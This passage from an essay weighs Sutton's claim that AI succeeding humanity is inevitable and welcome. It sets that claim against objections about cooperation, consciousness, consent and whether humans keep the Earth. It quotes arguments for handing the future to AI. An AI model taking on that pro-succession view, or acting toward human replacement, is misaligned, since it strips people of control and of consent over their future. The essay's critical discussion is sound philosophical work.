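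The claim that succession is inevitable is weaker than it looks. Countries can cooperate without a world government, as they did to save the ozone layer. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new technology to an open door that somebody still has to decide to walk through. Intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, either, since the cleverest people rarely run countries or own the most land. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas agreed with much of Sutton's thinking after an earlier talk but objected to equating intelligence with dominance.

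Sutton's argument is stronger if it concerns only the very long run, in which some country or company might eventually take any opportunity left open. But an inevitable change can still be bad. Patel pointed out that calling AIs our descendants doesn't make them good, because the Nazis were human too, and people would be right to worry about handing them the future. He would want to know what kind of change was coming before welcoming it. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over events anyway and that humanity's record is poor. A poor record is a reason to want improvement, but not a reason to expect it from machines.

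Much also depends on whether the successors would have experiences. Bostrom describes a future in which machines that are not conscious replace people. It could be rich and technically brilliant, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. Greaves's view that replacement need not be a catastrophe applies to successors that can feel as well as think, although she adds that unfeeling machines might create other beings that live well. Nobody yet has a reliable test for consciousness in machines, so an irreversible handover would mean gambling that the successors are conscious.

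Even if the machines were conscious and happy, the people they replaced could still have grounds to object. A stranger might make better use of a family's house, but that wouldn't entitle the stranger to it. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people had good reason to care about the human future as a shared project that their children and grandchildren would carry on. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed. Most people have not agreed to be replaced, and if replacement is inevitable, it is hard to see how it could depend on their consent.

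However, machines could flourish without human extinction. In the example where machine-directed output reached 99 per cent of the total, people still had twice as much as when they started. Someone who thinks machine minds would be valuable can hope for a great many of them and still insist that people keep the Earth, or enough of it to live on. Bostrom thinks permanently ruling out any radical change to human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. People who share that view could leave the choice to later generations, who could make it only if they were alive and still had some power.
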